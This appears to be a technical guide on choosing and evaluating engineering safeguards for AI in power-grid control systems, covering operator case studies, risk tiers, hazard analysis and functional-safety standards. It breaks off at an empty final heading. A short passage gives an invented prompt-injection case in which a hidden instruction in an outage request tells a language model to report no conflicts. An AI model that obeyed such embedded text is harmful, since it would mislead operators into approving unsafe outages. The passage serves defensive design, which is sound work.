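# Engineering controls for AI in power-system operational technology: selection and evaluation before deployment

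## How AI is used in power-system control, and how it can fail

Engineering controls for artificial intelligence (AI) in power systems, also called safeguards, are technical or procedural barriers that prevent or limit harm when an AI component produces a wrong output or an attacker takes it over. They do not rely on the AI working correctly. Examples include a fixed limit on the commands a model can send and a switch that lets an operator take the model out of service. Power companies need these controls because they now use machine-learning models, which learn patterns from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote, in the systems that run generators, substations and lines. Some have begun to add large language models, the type of text-producing model behind ChatGPT.

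Power-system controls are part of operational technology (OT), the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. A fault in OT can destroy a transformer or injure a line worker, whereas a fault in information technology (IT), such as email or billing, usually leads to financial loss or a privacy breach.

### From the sensor to the control room

Networks carry electricity at thousands to hundreds of thousands of volts, so instrument transformers scale voltage and current down to levels that electronics can measure. A relay compares these measurements with fixed settings. When it detects a short circuit, it signals a circuit breaker to open and disconnect the faulty equipment. Engineers call relays and breakers together "protection". They act on local measurements, without instructions from the control room.

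Local controllers continuously adjust equipment to keep it near a target. For example, a governor adjusts a turbine's power to hold the frequency, and an inverter controls what a solar plant or battery feeds into the line. A remote terminal unit in each substation collects readings, sends them to the control room and carries commands back. The control room's software is called SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition). It typically refreshes its readings every few seconds, raises alarms and lets an operator open a breaker many kilometres away.

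Companies that run transmission networks also use an energy management system (EMS). This software estimates the condition of the whole network from imperfect readings, works out what would happen if a line or generator failed, and helps decide how much each generator should produce. Its users include balancing authorities, which match electricity supply to demand in real time within a region, according to *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* (2025), a briefing by Tim Roxey and a working group of control-system suppliers.

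Engineers commonly sort all this equipment by the Purdue model, whose numbered levels run from the physical process up to the company's business network. In *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies used the model to show where AI appears or could appear. Their list covers every industry and does not mention relays or the EMS. The middle column below places relays and the EMS by the agencies' descriptions of each level, and companies may draw the boundaries differently.

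| Purdue level | Equipment in a power company | AI uses that the agencies list |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Instrument transformers, breakers | Data for training models |
| 1: local controllers | Relays, remote terminal units, inverter controls | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies or balance load |
| 2: local supervisory | SCADA and operators' screens | Early warning of equipment trouble |
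| 3: site-wide supervisory | EMS, archives of past readings | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: enterprise and business | Planning, purchasing, billing | Language models and software agents for business work, analysis of exported OT data |

Predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5, according to CISA and its partners. Language models have since been used closer to the control room, as the Californian case below shows.

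### How fast each control acts

The level shows where an AI component sits. How quickly its output takes effect is just as important, because a safeguard that acts too late gives no protection. The figures here are typical and vary between networks.

Protection systems disconnect a faulted high-voltage line within roughly a tenth of a second. A modern relay needs one or two cycles of alternating current (about 17 milliseconds each at 60 hertz) to recognise the fault, and the breaker needs a few more to interrupt the current. This is too fast for a person to take part in the decision, and usually too fast for a model that has to send data to a distant server and wait for the answer.

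Frequency and voltage control work in seconds. When a large generator fails, the governors on other generators start raising output within seconds, and a central controller then sends revised targets every few seconds. Generators correct their own voltage even faster, while transformers that change voltage in steps often wait half a minute or more to avoid needless wear. An operator can watch these controls and stop them, but cannot check each adjustment.

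Dispatch, the choice of which generators run and at what output, happens on a timescale of minutes; many US markets recalculate it every five minutes. A person may have time to read an AI recommendation, compare it with other information and reject it, as long as recommendations do not arrive faster than anyone can read them.

The example feeder is an imaginary 12.47 kV distribution line, and all its figures are illustrative. A learned controller sets the reactive power of the line's solar inverters and a battery every 10 seconds. Reactive power is the part of alternating-current power that flows back and forth without delivering net energy, and changing it raises or lowers the local voltage. The controller has to keep the voltage between 0.95 and 1.05 per unit (pu), or 95 to 105 per cent of the nominal value, which is about 11.8 to 13.1 kV.

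This controller issues settings 8,640 times a day, too many for a person to approve each one. The relay at the head of the feeder would not help much against a bad setting, because it detects the high current of a short circuit, and a line at 1.07 pu produces no such current. Customers' equipment could run above its intended voltage for hours while the protection worked as designed. The feeder therefore needs an automatic safeguard that measures voltage and acts within seconds.

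### Where grid operators use AI today

The same forecast can be harmless or dangerous depending on what happens to it next. Advisory AI gives predictions or recommendations on which a person must act. Closed-loop AI changes equipment settings, or activates power plants, without a person approving each change. (Finer levels of autonomy exist between the two.)

The clearest closed-loop case in a transmission control room comes from Swissgrid, the Swiss national grid operator. Swissgrid has to buy control energy, which is extra or reduced generation that corrects a mismatch between supply and demand. Its tool, the Optimizer Autopilot, began as decision support. Operators were sceptical and hardly used it, partly because it took so much time, and Swissgrid brought interns into the control centre to raise the usage rate. Between January and May 2025, the company turned the tool into an autopilot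 that decides what control energy the grid needs and activates it automatically, as Steiner describes in *Artificial intelligence in grid operations*, a company article of February 2026. Operators keep an overview and regularly check the results.

Swissgrid's pages differ on how established this service is. The project page, *Optimizer Autopilot*, still refers to a successful "pilot application", although it also describes activation by AI as current practice. In April 2026, Swissgrid's *Publication of the Strategic Grid 2040* (2026) credited the tool, together with better procurement processes, with most of a fall in procurement costs from CHF 684.5 million in 2024 to CHF 462.6 million in 2025. This suggests that the tool was in regular use through much of 2025. The publication does not separate the AI's share of the saving from the rest, and the cost figures do not measure how often the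 tool makes poor choices.

The tool also works on a slower part of grid control. Swissgrid first uses manual frequency restoration reserve, which providers deliver over minutes, and keeps the faster automatic reserve for critical situations. If the AI chose poorly, Swissgrid would therefore normally still have some faster, conventional means of correction. The Swiss case is good evidence that an operator will let AI act without approval on a timescale of minutes, but it provides little evidence about faster control.

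Advisory use is more common. ERCOT, which manages about 90 per cent of Texas's electric load, has deployed two tools that forecast the energy stored in batteries and large flexible loads, respectively. They forecast two hours, a day and a week ahead and update every hour, as ERCOT reported in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025). Staff use the forecasts to identify and analyse problems in the market. A second project, which would detect faulty input data behind abnormal prices, was still in development in August 2025. The same review lists many other possible applications that ERCOT has yet to examine in detail.

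California's grid operator, CAISO, has gone further with language models, using them to review outage requests, in which owners ask to take a line or generator out of service for maintenance. *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, by Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan, described a prototype that looks for anomalies in requests and recommends next steps, with operators making the final decision. By mid-2026 the tool was in production and analysed more than 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes each night, according to *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, Khuhro's account of a conference panel where CAISO presented its results. Khuhro is a senior vice president at OATI, which supplies the tool, so the performance figures deserve some caution. In his account, the tool remains advisory, and reviewers see the evidence behind each recommendation and retain final authority.

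On local networks, AI similar to the example feeder's controller has mostly stayed in research. The German utility Stadtwerk am See and its partners developed prototype AI controllers for low-voltage lines and tested them in simulation with data from an industrial estate, according to NS Energy's *DSOs Turn to AI for Grid Stability*. One obstacle was that distribution companies often know very little about conditions on individual lines, and a controller cannot regulate voltage without measurements.

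Promising pilots can also end for reasons unrelated to accuracy. PJM, which operates the grid in all or part of 13 US states and the District of Columbia, found a machine-learning model that forecast some power exchanges with its neighbours exceptionally well. It ended the project because it had no dedicated staff to evaluate and maintain the model (Walter, Cabezas and colleagues, 2024, *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence*).

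Nobody outside the companies knows how complete this picture is. On 17 September 2026 New York's utility regulator ordered electric, gas and water companies to file an inventory of every AI use within 60 days. Further reports will follow twice a year, according to WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026). Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* lists some uses already known there, including equipment inspection at Consolidated Edison and the analysis of drone data on vegetation at the New York Power Authority. Connecticut's attorney general has asked for a similar review because the extent of AI use by utilities there is not public, WSHU reported in *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026). The cases named above are those that operators and vendors chose to publicise, so successes are probably overrepresented.

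### How AI in a control system causes harm

An AI component can make errors in conditions unlike those it was trained on. It can also lose accuracy as the grid changes, or someone can manipulate it. These failures may have the same physical result, such as a wrong voltage setting, but their warning signs differ.

A model's accuracy on past data is a poor guide to how it will behave in conditions outside the range of those data. For example, a random forest predicts by averaging values from its training data, so it cannot predict anything higher than the highest value in those data. ERCOT combines random forests with other kinds of model in its forecasts, and runs an additional neural network for some extreme weather.

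During the Texas winter storm of February 2021, demand peaked at 69 gigawatts, compared with 57 for a typical winter peak and 67 for the "extreme" case, according to figures that Kroposki (2025) presented in *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations*. No AI failed in that event, but a model trained on earlier Texas winters would have had no comparable demand to learn from when operators most needed a good forecast.

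Combinations of failures raise the same difficulty. During a violent windstorm in 2022, PJM faced 16 transmission outages at once and had to guard against 10 more possible failures. Its tools and procedures were mainly suited to one failure and one overloaded element at a time. PJM engineers later tested a machine-learning method for choosing which customers to disconnect in such a case. Walter and colleagues report that the tests succeeded, but that PJM still concluded after internal discussion that an operator would have to verify each plan.

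Operators that use AI may create unfamiliar conditions for those that don't. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* reports that, in thousands of simulations of a power grid, overall performance began to slip as more operators used AI, because those operators chose from a wider range of actions and the rest struggled to respond to their unexpected moves. This result comes from simulations in a working paper, so it is only grounds for concern, but it does mean that testing one company's model in isolation could miss a problem.

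Language models introduce their own kind of error, plausible but false answers that researchers call hallucinations. Alex Anderson of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory told a panel described by Khuhro that these models invent categories of grid data and sometimes ignore instructions. Designers also usually build some randomness into a language model's output, so the same question can produce different answers, and checking one answer does not verify the next.

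The second failure is drift, in which a model becomes less accurate as the grid or its data move away from what the model was trained on, even though the software stays the same. In PJM's area, weekday peak load fell by 10.4 per cent on average between March and May 2020, when pandemic restrictions changed how people used energy. Walter and colleagues use this episode to show how relationships that a model learned can stop holding.

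That change was at least sudden and widely known. Most drift is slower, and the same engineers warn that it can be hard to tell when a gradual decline justifies retraining the model or falling back on another system. On the example feeder, new rooftop solar panels might push afternoon voltages a little higher each month without any single day looking alarming. ERCOT expects to create and tune its models continuously because its grid is changing, "sometimes at a very fast pace".

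Manipulation differs from both because an attacker chooses the error and its timing. The attacker can corrupt the model's training data (data poisoning) or alter the trained model itself. Falsifying live measurements requires no access to the model. Suppose an attacker subtracted 0.06 pu from every voltage reading on the example feeder. The controller would hold the reported voltage at 1.00 pu while the real voltage was 1.06 pu, above the limit, and every screen fed by the same readings would show a normal voltage.

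Language models open another route, prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in text that the model reads as ordinary input. For example, if a language model reviewed outage requests, an attacker with permission only to submit them could request work on an important line and include an instruction to report no conflicts with other outages. If the model followed the instruction and a hurried reviewer trusted its summary, the operator could approve two outages that should never coincide.

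These manipulation examples are invented because there is little public evidence from grids. Walter and colleagues name data poisoning as a risk without citing an incident, and CISA and its partners do the same for prompt injection. The lack of published cases offers little reassurance because few closed-loop systems are in service and companies disclose little about them.

### The joint guidance of December 2025

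The source of the Purdue table above is the most widely backed official advice on these risks. Nine agencies from seven countries published it on 3 December 2025. The three American agencies are CISA, the National Security Agency's Artificial Intelligence Security Center and the FBI. The others are the national cyber-security authorities of Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. BP and several security and networking companies contributed.

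CISA and its partners organise their advice under four principles:

1. Understand AI, including its particular risks and the way developers build it securely.
2. Consider whether AI suits the intended use in OT, and what it means for data, suppliers and existing equipment.
3. Establish governance and assurance, which covers responsibilities, testing and regulation.
4. Embed oversight and failsafe practices in AI and in the OT systems that contain it. (The introduction words this one as "safety and security practices".)

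The agencies focus on machine learning, language models and AI agents (programs that can act on their own). They note that their advice may also help with older statistical methods and rule-based automation. The advice is voluntary and does not create or override any legal duty.

It also covers every kind of critical infrastructure, from dams and wastewater plants to traffic systems. Its worked example forecasts maintenance for an industrial generator, where the stated risk is replacing equipment too early. A wrong command to a live network would have much worse consequences. The agencies warn that AI may not meet the strict timing needs of OT and that those needs vary greatly between sectors, but they set no time limits for the grid. A power company has to work out its own limits, starting with how quickly a wrong AI output could do damage.

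## Deciding what the AI is allowed to do

Before choosing safeguards, a power company has to decide whether a job needs AI and how far the AI may act by itself. These decisions determine which errors can affect the equipment.

### Does the job need AI?

CISA and its partners advise companies to check whether an established technology meets the need before they pursue a newer and more complex AI system. The comparison includes security, performance, complexity, cost and the effect on safety. A company also has to consider whether it can maintain the AI. PJM gave up an accurate forecasting model because it could not maintain it.

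Voltage control on a distribution line has two main conventional options. In the simpler one, each inverter follows a fixed curve that sets its reactive power according to the voltage it measures. An engineer can check every output of the curve in advance, and the inverter keeps working when communications fail, but it doesn't react to a problem at the other end of the line. The other option is optimisation, in which a program calculates the best combination of settings from an explicit electrical model of the line. This coordinates all the inverters and can treat the voltage limits as strict conditions, but the quality of the settings depends on the accuracy of the model.

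A learned controller needs no explicit model of the line while it runs and may find good settings faster, but the company can no longer check its outputs in advance. To compare all three methods fairly, the company should run them on the same simulated year, including storms, failed sensors and lost communications, and record the worst voltage as well as the average performance. Before it sees the results, it should decide how much improvement it requires. In their fictional generator example, CISA and its partners set targets of 25 per cent less downtime and 15 per cent lower maintenance costs.

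Suppose that, on the example feeder, some customers are outside the voltage limits for 60 hours a year with the fixed curve, 12 with optimisation and 9 with the learned controller. The three-hour improvement over optimisation would hardly justify using a component that is much harder to verify. The company might still prefer the learned controller if it could not keep the optimiser's model of the line up to date, although changes to the line could also make the learned controller perform worse over time. The rest of the example assumes that the company chose the learned controller.

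### Autonomy, consequence and risk tiers

An AI component's level of autonomy is how much it can do before a person steps in. Companies define these levels differently, but five levels cover most cases.

| Level | What the AI does | What a person does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display | Shows an estimate or forecast | Decides what it means and what to do | ERCOT's battery forecasts |
| Recommendation | Proposes a specific action | Carries it out or rejects it | CAISO's review of outage requests |
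| Action after approval | Prepares a command and sends it once a person accepts | Approves each command | A switching plan that waits for an operator's click |
| Supervised closed loop | Sends commands by itself | Watches and can stop it | Swissgrid's autopilot, the example feeder |
| Unsupervised action | Sends commands by itself | Learns of them afterwards, if at all | A model that changes relay settings within milliseconds |

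The first three levels are advisory AI and the last two are closed-loop AI. CISA and its partners recommend limiting active control by AI when no human is in the loop, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it.

The risk of an AI use depends on the consequences of failure as well as on the AI's autonomy. *Cognito Framework Workbook* (Jones, Stewart and colleagues, 2026), a self-assessment for grid companies from Idaho National Laboratory, sorts 25 uses of AI into four levels of consequence (Low, Moderate, High and Highest). Cameras that detect wildfire smoke send no commands to the grid, but they rank as High because a missed fire can kill people. Software that switches customers' appliances to reduce peak demand ranks only as Moderate, because each device has little effect and people oversee the total. *Managing Risks of AI Tools in Power Utilities* (Parhizkar and Haghighat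 Manesh) likewise places decision support alongside operational uses in its higher-risk group, separate from ordinary office uses.

A company can combine autonomy and consequence in a table of risk tiers, such as the illustrative one below. Tier 1 uses need ordinary software checks. Tier 2 uses also need a hazard analysis and a tested fallback, and tier 3 uses need all of these plus safeguards that work independently of the AI. The company does not permit tier 4 uses.

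| | Low | Moderate | High | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Recommendation | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Action after approval | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Supervised closed loop | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Unsupervised action | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

The example feeder is a supervised closed loop with High consequences, so it falls in tier 3. (Legal risk classes follow their own definitions, and a low tier here does not exempt a company from them.)

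Some methods add up risk factors instead of using a table. In *AI systems in the energy sector*, Heymann, Huang and colleagues answered seven yes-or-no questions about each of six AI systems for electricity transmission and energy policy. The questions included whether the system uses live data and whether a failure could cause harm beyond the local area. They rated fully automated grid control the riskiest, with six yes answers, and considered an assistant for operators more feasible.

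Heymann and colleagues weight every question equally in their base case, which produces the same ranking as counting the yes answers. A Swiss tool that estimates electricity savings from smart-meter data therefore ranks level with one that assesses whether the grid can survive a sudden failure, although they expect no direct harm from the Swiss tool. Five of the six experts they interviewed gave widespread harm the most weight. For control systems, it makes sense to go further and let a severe physical consequence set a minimum tier, regardless of the other answers.

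### Idaho National Laboratory's Cognito framework

Cognito has five steps, which start with a company's vague wish to use AI and end with a list of safeguards. The company compares AI uses with one another in these steps, but considers what happens without AI only in an optional worksheet. It therefore has to compare AI with conventional control separately.

In **Step 1**, the company describes the problem by rating the relevant part of its operations from 1 (ad hoc) to 5 (optimised) and writing down a specific need. Jones and colleagues give the example of outage scheduling that takes six hours against a target of two. For the example feeder, the need would be to reduce the 60 hours a year in which customers' voltage is outside the limits.

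**Step 2** matches the need to a use in the catalogue, which also rates how ready the technology is. For the example feeder, the closest entry is managing solar plants, batteries and other small resources on local networks, which is rated High for consequence and "Ready Now" for readiness. The readiness rating covers a broad class of commercial software and does not show that learned voltage controllers, which have mostly stayed in research, are ready.

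**Step 3** checks whether the company can manage the project under six headings: risk, data, money, staff, governance and objectives. For risk, the team scores nine kinds of consequence from 0 to 5 and adds up the scores. A total of up to 15 is Low, 16 to 30 is Medium, and anything above 30 is High. As an illustration, the example feeder might score 3 each for safety and equipment damage, 2 each for lost service, cost and reputation, 1 each for outage duration and reliability statistics, and 0 each for privacy and lost data. The total is 14, which is Low, although the catalogue rates the same use as High.

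Jones and colleagues require their deeper risk analysis only for uses that score medium or high. A use with the maximum safety score of 5, which covers possible deaths, would still count as Low if it scored 0 elsewhere, and so would skip the analysis. A company can avoid this by taking the higher of the two ratings and by requiring the deeper analysis for any serious safety score. That analysis records which decisions the AI makes, when it must stop and alert a person, and what happens if it is unavailable, wrong or slow.

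A company can stop at this point with a first risk assessment, or complete the other headings and continue.

**Step 4** is to turn the idea into a written plan, including what the AI will not do, and decide whether to build the system, buy it or work with a partner. The plan for the example feeder would let the controller set only reactive power. The controller could not change the battery's charging, open breakers or alter relay settings.

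Step 5 selects safeguards through questions such as whether operators can take over without restarting the system and what safe state it returns to when an output exceeds its expected bounds. The web version, Idaho National Laboratory's *COGNITO*, calls for safeguards proportionate to the consequences. Neither version gives specific limits, so engineers have to work them out.

Jones and colleagues illustrate the steps with an unnamed utility that wanted to use AI to plan outages at its power plants. In step 3, the team found that the utility's data were scattered across several systems and that its company agreements did not authorise the ChatGPT-based tool it had planned to use. The team switched to an approved service before writing any code. This is a good result for a planning tool, but it provides little evidence of whether Cognito would catch a dangerous flaw in a controller.

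### EPRI's SAFERai.power

EPRI, a non-profit energy research organisation, started SAFERai.power because companies currently have to invent their own ways to assess AI. In its launch statement of 6 August, EPRI (2026) promised a risk framework with autonomy levels and tiers of use, templates for recording evidence about an AI system, and an open-source assessment tool. More than 25 founding members are contributing, including PJM, Duke Energy, Microsoft and NERC, which oversees the reliability of the North American grid.

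EPRI's *SAFERai* project page lists four classes of autonomy: advisory systems, supervised action, guarded autonomy and exceptional autonomous use. Safeguards are to become stronger as the AI gains access to more systems and permission to change settings. EPRI also plans to collect evidence about a product separately from evidence about its installation, because a sound product can still be unsafe with the wrong permissions or poorly trained staff.

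At the launch, EPRI had published descriptions of these parts but no framework, template or tool that a company could apply. It had named the four classes but not defined them. The plan schedules version 1.0 for months 13 to 18, which would be August 2027 to January 2028 if the first month was August 2026. EPRI aims to release the full toolkit in 2028. Companies that decide before then cannot rely on it, but they can easily adopt its separation of product evidence from installation evidence now.

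### Finding the hazards on the example feeder

A risk tier shows how much care a use needs, but not what could go wrong. To identify what could go wrong, engineers can use system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A system can cause harm even when every part works as designed, so STPA starts from commands rather than from broken components, where older methods often start.

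The team first lists the harms it wants to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. It then draws a diagram of who or what controls each piece of equipment and what information comes back. For each command, the team asks how harm could result if the controller gives it, doesn't give it, gives it at the wrong time or holds it too long. Finally, it looks for the causes of each harmful case and writes requirements to prevent it.

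On the example feeder, three solar plants and a battery are near the far end of the line. Together they can supply or absorb up to 2 megavars (Mvar) of reactive power. The controller reads the voltage at the substation, the middle of the line and the far end. A transformer at the substation also corrects the voltage in steps, after a 30-second delay. An operator can switch the controller off. These figures are illustrative.

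Changing the reactive power at the far end by ΔQ changes the voltage there, in per unit, by roughly

ΔV ≈ X × ΔQ / V²

where X is the reactance between the source and the far end in ohms, ΔQ is in Mvar and V is the nominal voltage in kilovolts. With a reactance of 3.1 ohms, 1 Mvar changes the voltage by 3.1 / 12.47², or about 0.02 pu.

Suppose that on a sunny afternoon the solar plants would push the voltage at the far end to 1.07 pu without the controller. The controller brings it down to 1.03 pu by absorbing 2 Mvar. A single wrong setting that made it supply 2 Mvar instead would push the voltage towards about 1.11 pu unless another device intervened.

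The team identifies five hazards:

1. The voltage exceeds 1.05 pu and damages customers' equipment.
2. The voltage falls below 0.95 pu, so motors overheat or equipment shuts down.
3. The voltage swings repeatedly, which makes lights flicker and wears out the transformer's switching mechanism.
4. The current exceeds the rating of the line or a device, which overheats.
5. The inverters keep a disconnected section live while a crew works on it.

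The table applies the four questions to the command "raise reactive power".

| Question | When it causes harm | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Given? | The voltage is already high, but a faulty sensor reads low | 1 |
| | The line is already close to its current limit | 4 |
| | A breaker has just opened, and the extra reactive power helps to keep the isolated section live | 5 |
| Not given? | Solar output falls at sunset while demand rises | 2 |
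| Mistimed? | The transformer has already corrected the same dip, so the two corrections add up | 1, 3 |
| Held too long? | The link fails after the evening peak, and the inverters keep the old setting as demand falls overnight | 1 |

In the last row, every decision by the AI was correct. A team using Cognito's three failure modes (unavailable, wrong or slow) could note the lost link, but those modes do not point to the old setting that stays in place. STPA does, and the team can then write a requirement for it, for example that inverters must drop any setting the controller has not renewed within 30 seconds.

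STPA does not show how likely each case is, so a company with numerical risk targets needs a further calculation. Its results also depend on what the drawing includes. If the team had left out the transformer, it would probably have missed that the two corrections add together.

### The dispute over language models

CISA and its partners are firmest about language models, which they write "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. They argue that AI may be too unreliable to make critical decisions independently, and that a hallucinated answer could lead operators into unsafe conditions or damage equipment. Automated decisions may also change over time, and closely linked actions increase the risk that one failure sets off others. They add that people often cannot trace why a language model gave an answer, which makes errors hard to find and audit.

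The agencies support this with general reasoning and cite no error rates or incidents from power grids. Their position is narrower than a ban because they define safety as physical safety and accept both AI recommendations to operators and language models for business work.

*Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) makes the case for wider use of AI. About 140 control centres in the United States process data from hundreds of thousands of substations every few seconds. Choi and colleagues, most of them at the National Renewable Energy Laboratory, propose eGridGPT to help operators cope with this volume. It would coordinate several AI agents and a digital twin, a simulation that mirrors the real grid. Its tasks could include matching alarms to actions and estimating conditions where measurements are missing.

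Choi and colleagues also argue that pretrained models make companies less dependent on AI experts. That is doubtful for a control room, where someone still has to evaluate the model. They call for rigorous testing, validation and human oversight, and their argument is mostly about what the models could do.

Official interest has continued since then. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reported in July that the US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission funds AI tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time. This funding is not evidence that the tools are safe.

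Both sides want people to stay in charge but disagree about when advice becomes a decision. If a language model summarises 300 alarms during an emergency and omits the important one, an operator who relies on the summary has made the decision in name only. Jones and colleagues are similarly strict. Their catalogue places language models that recommend actions during complex events at the Highest consequence level, alongside fully autonomous control, and rates both as "Future State".

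The time available to check an AI's output is a better basis for deciding what it may do than whether a person has to approve that output. CAISO's reviewers can compare a recommendation about tomorrow's outage with the evidence behind it, but an operator with two minutes to prevent an overload usually can't. On current evidence, language models are suitable for work that a person or a conventional calculation can check in full before it affects the grid. On the example feeder, a language model could draft a weekly summary of voltage alarms for an engineer to compare with the logs, but it would not be allowed to send settings to the inverters.

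## Working out how much protection is needed and choosing the safeguards

Layer-of-protection analysis, a method from the chemical industry, adds the likelihoods that a hazard analysis such as STPA leaves out. The team estimates how often a dangerous situation arises and decides how often it can accept the resulting harm. It then adds safeguards until the calculated frequency of harm falls below that target:

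frequency of harm = frequency of demands × PFD₁ × PFD₂ × PFD₃ …

A demand is an event that requires a safeguard to work, such as the arrival of a harmful command. The probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the chance that the safeguard fails when a demand occurs. A PFD of 0.01 means it fails on one demand in a hundred, on average.

The multiplication is valid only for layers of protection, which are safeguards that can each stop the harmful event alone and do not share a cause of failure with the others. An alarm is not a layer if nobody has time to respond to it, and two checks that read the same sensor count as one layer because both fail if the sensor fails.

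### PFD and the safety integrity levels of IEC 61508

The PFD of a simple device depends on how often it breaks and how often someone tests it. Suppose a relay develops a hidden fault once in 50 years on average, and a technician tests it every year. A fault would go unnoticed for about six months on average, so the relay would be out of order for half a year in every 50, a PFD of 0.01. With a test every five years, the PFD would rise to about 0.05.

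IEC 61508 is the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for functional safety, the part of safety that depends on protective systems working correctly. It sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs), each ten times stricter than the one before. The right-hand column applies when the safety function is needed more than once a year.

| SIL | PFD, for demands up to once a year | Dangerous failures per hour, for more frequent demands |
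|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million |

Reducing one harmful command a year to one harmful event in 10,000 years requires a PFD of 0.0001. A single device would need to meet SIL 3, but two independent SIL 1 devices, each with a PFD of 0.01, would give the same figure.

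A SIL also sets requirements for how engineers specify, design and test the device, because it can fail through software mistakes as well as random breakdowns. A software mistake is present in every copy from the first day. The standard deals with such mistakes mainly through disciplined development, in which engineers trace each function back to a written requirement.

### Why a neural network seldom has a defensible failure rate

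A trained neural network has no written requirement for each of its outputs, so a reviewer cannot trace a wrong setting to a line of code that contradicts the specification.

A neural network also fails differently from a relay. Once its weights are fixed, it gives the same output for the same input, and it fails when the grid produces inputs that it handles badly. Its failure rate therefore depends on the weather, the season and the line as much as on the network itself, so a rate that a supplier measured on one feeder may be wrong for another.

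Testing could in principle show how often a controller issues harmful commands, but it takes too long. If a controller runs for some period without a harmful command, the highest rate consistent with that record, at 95 per cent confidence, is about three divided by the length of the period. Three years without one support a claim of at most one harmful command a year. Supporting a claim of at most one every 10,000 years would take 30,000 years without a harmful command, under conditions that stayed the same. Simulation can cover many years of operation quickly, but only with the storms and sensor faults that its designers included.

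The main international guidance on this problem is ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report that India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). According to TR 5469, statistical testing gives a confidence interval for an AI system's error rate rather than a hard upper bound, and the interval holds only if the test data are similar enough to the data in service. The report suggests testing rare but severe events more often than they occur. This is a good way to find faults, but the results need reweighting before they can be read as a yearly rate.

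The network's own confidence score does not solve the problem. TR 5469 warns that classifiers often fail silently, giving confident but wrong outputs. Retraining weakens the evidence further, because the company tested the old version.

One exception is a small, fixed network with two or three inputs, which engineers can check over its whole operating range, much as they would check a table of settings. Mathematical proofs can also show that small changes in the input do not alter a network's classification, but TR 5469 notes that extending such guarantees to large networks remains difficult.

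For most learned controllers, the practical approach is to give the AI no credit for reducing risk in the calculation and to meet the integrity requirement with safeguards that contain no AI. Carmakers face the same difficulty. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes a separate monitor that detects when an AI component has failed and puts the vehicle into a safe state, so that the safety argument rests on the monitor. This applies only partly to power systems. A car can often stop safely, but a distribution line has to keep supplying its customers, so choosing its safe state takes more thought.

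### How TR 5469 classifies AI by use and technology

TR 5469 sorts AI along two axes. One is how closely the AI is involved in a safety function, meaning one that brings equipment to a safe state or keeps it there. The grid examples in this table are illustrative.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Grid example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Can make automatic decisions within a safety system | A neural network that decides when a relay trips |
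| A2 | Works within a safety system but makes no automatic decisions | A model that looks for faults in the relay's hardware |
| B1 | Helps to develop a safety function that can then decide automatically | A tool that generates relay logic |
| B2 | Helps with development, with no automatic decisions | A tool that suggests test cases |
| C | Is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | The example feeder's controller |
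| D | Is outside the safety function and cannot affect it, because of separation and control of its behaviour | A forecasting model that runs on an exported copy of the data |

The other axis describes how well engineers can assess the technology. They can develop and review Class I technology with existing safety standards. Class II needs additional methods to fill the gaps in those standards, and no adequate methods were known for Class III when the report appeared. One product can contain technology from several classes. The software libraries that run a neural network may be Class I, while the deep-learning model is more likely to be Class II or III.

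Under TR 5469, existing safety methods are sufficient for every class at level D and for Class I at every level. Class II technology at levels A1 to C needs additional requirements. TR 5469 offers no accepted method for Class III technology at those levels. It also assumes that AI at levels A1 to C learns only during development, and allows learning in service only at level D.

The example feeder's controller belongs at level C because each harmful command is a demand on the safeguards. TR 5469 illustrates level C with this effect, a change in the demand rate on a safety system. The company would therefore have to freeze the controller's training before installation and justify treating it as Class II. If the company couldn't do both, it would have to separate the controller from the safety functions well enough to claim level D, or choose a conventional controller. Level D would be hard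 to claim for a device that sends commands to the inverters every 10 seconds.

TR 5469 presents its table as an example and, as a technical report, sets no requirements. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will have one part with requirements, one with guidance and one with worked examples. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* project notice describes the requirements part, and BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* describes the guidance part. The requirements cover conventional safety functions that keep an AI-controlled system safe, which is the arrangement on the example feeder. The worked examples were still a committee draft when comments closed on 11 April 2026, according to the project page for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*.

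IEC 61508 is also under revision. The vote on the third edition's general requirements closes on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026), and The 61508 Association expects publication in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). The new edition clarifies how AI fits within the standard's scope but won't provide a method for certifying a neural network.

Practitioners' opinions may change before the standards do. In October 2025, Michael Kindermann, head of functional safety at the sensor manufacturer Pepperl+Fuchs, expected that anyone then using AI in a safety function would have to explain why they took the risk. He added, in *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI* (2025), that engineers might one day have to explain why they did not use AI that could have prevented an accident. The second point is a fair argument for adding AI as an extra source of warnings, but a much weaker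 one for removing a conventional protection layer.

### The calculation for the example feeder

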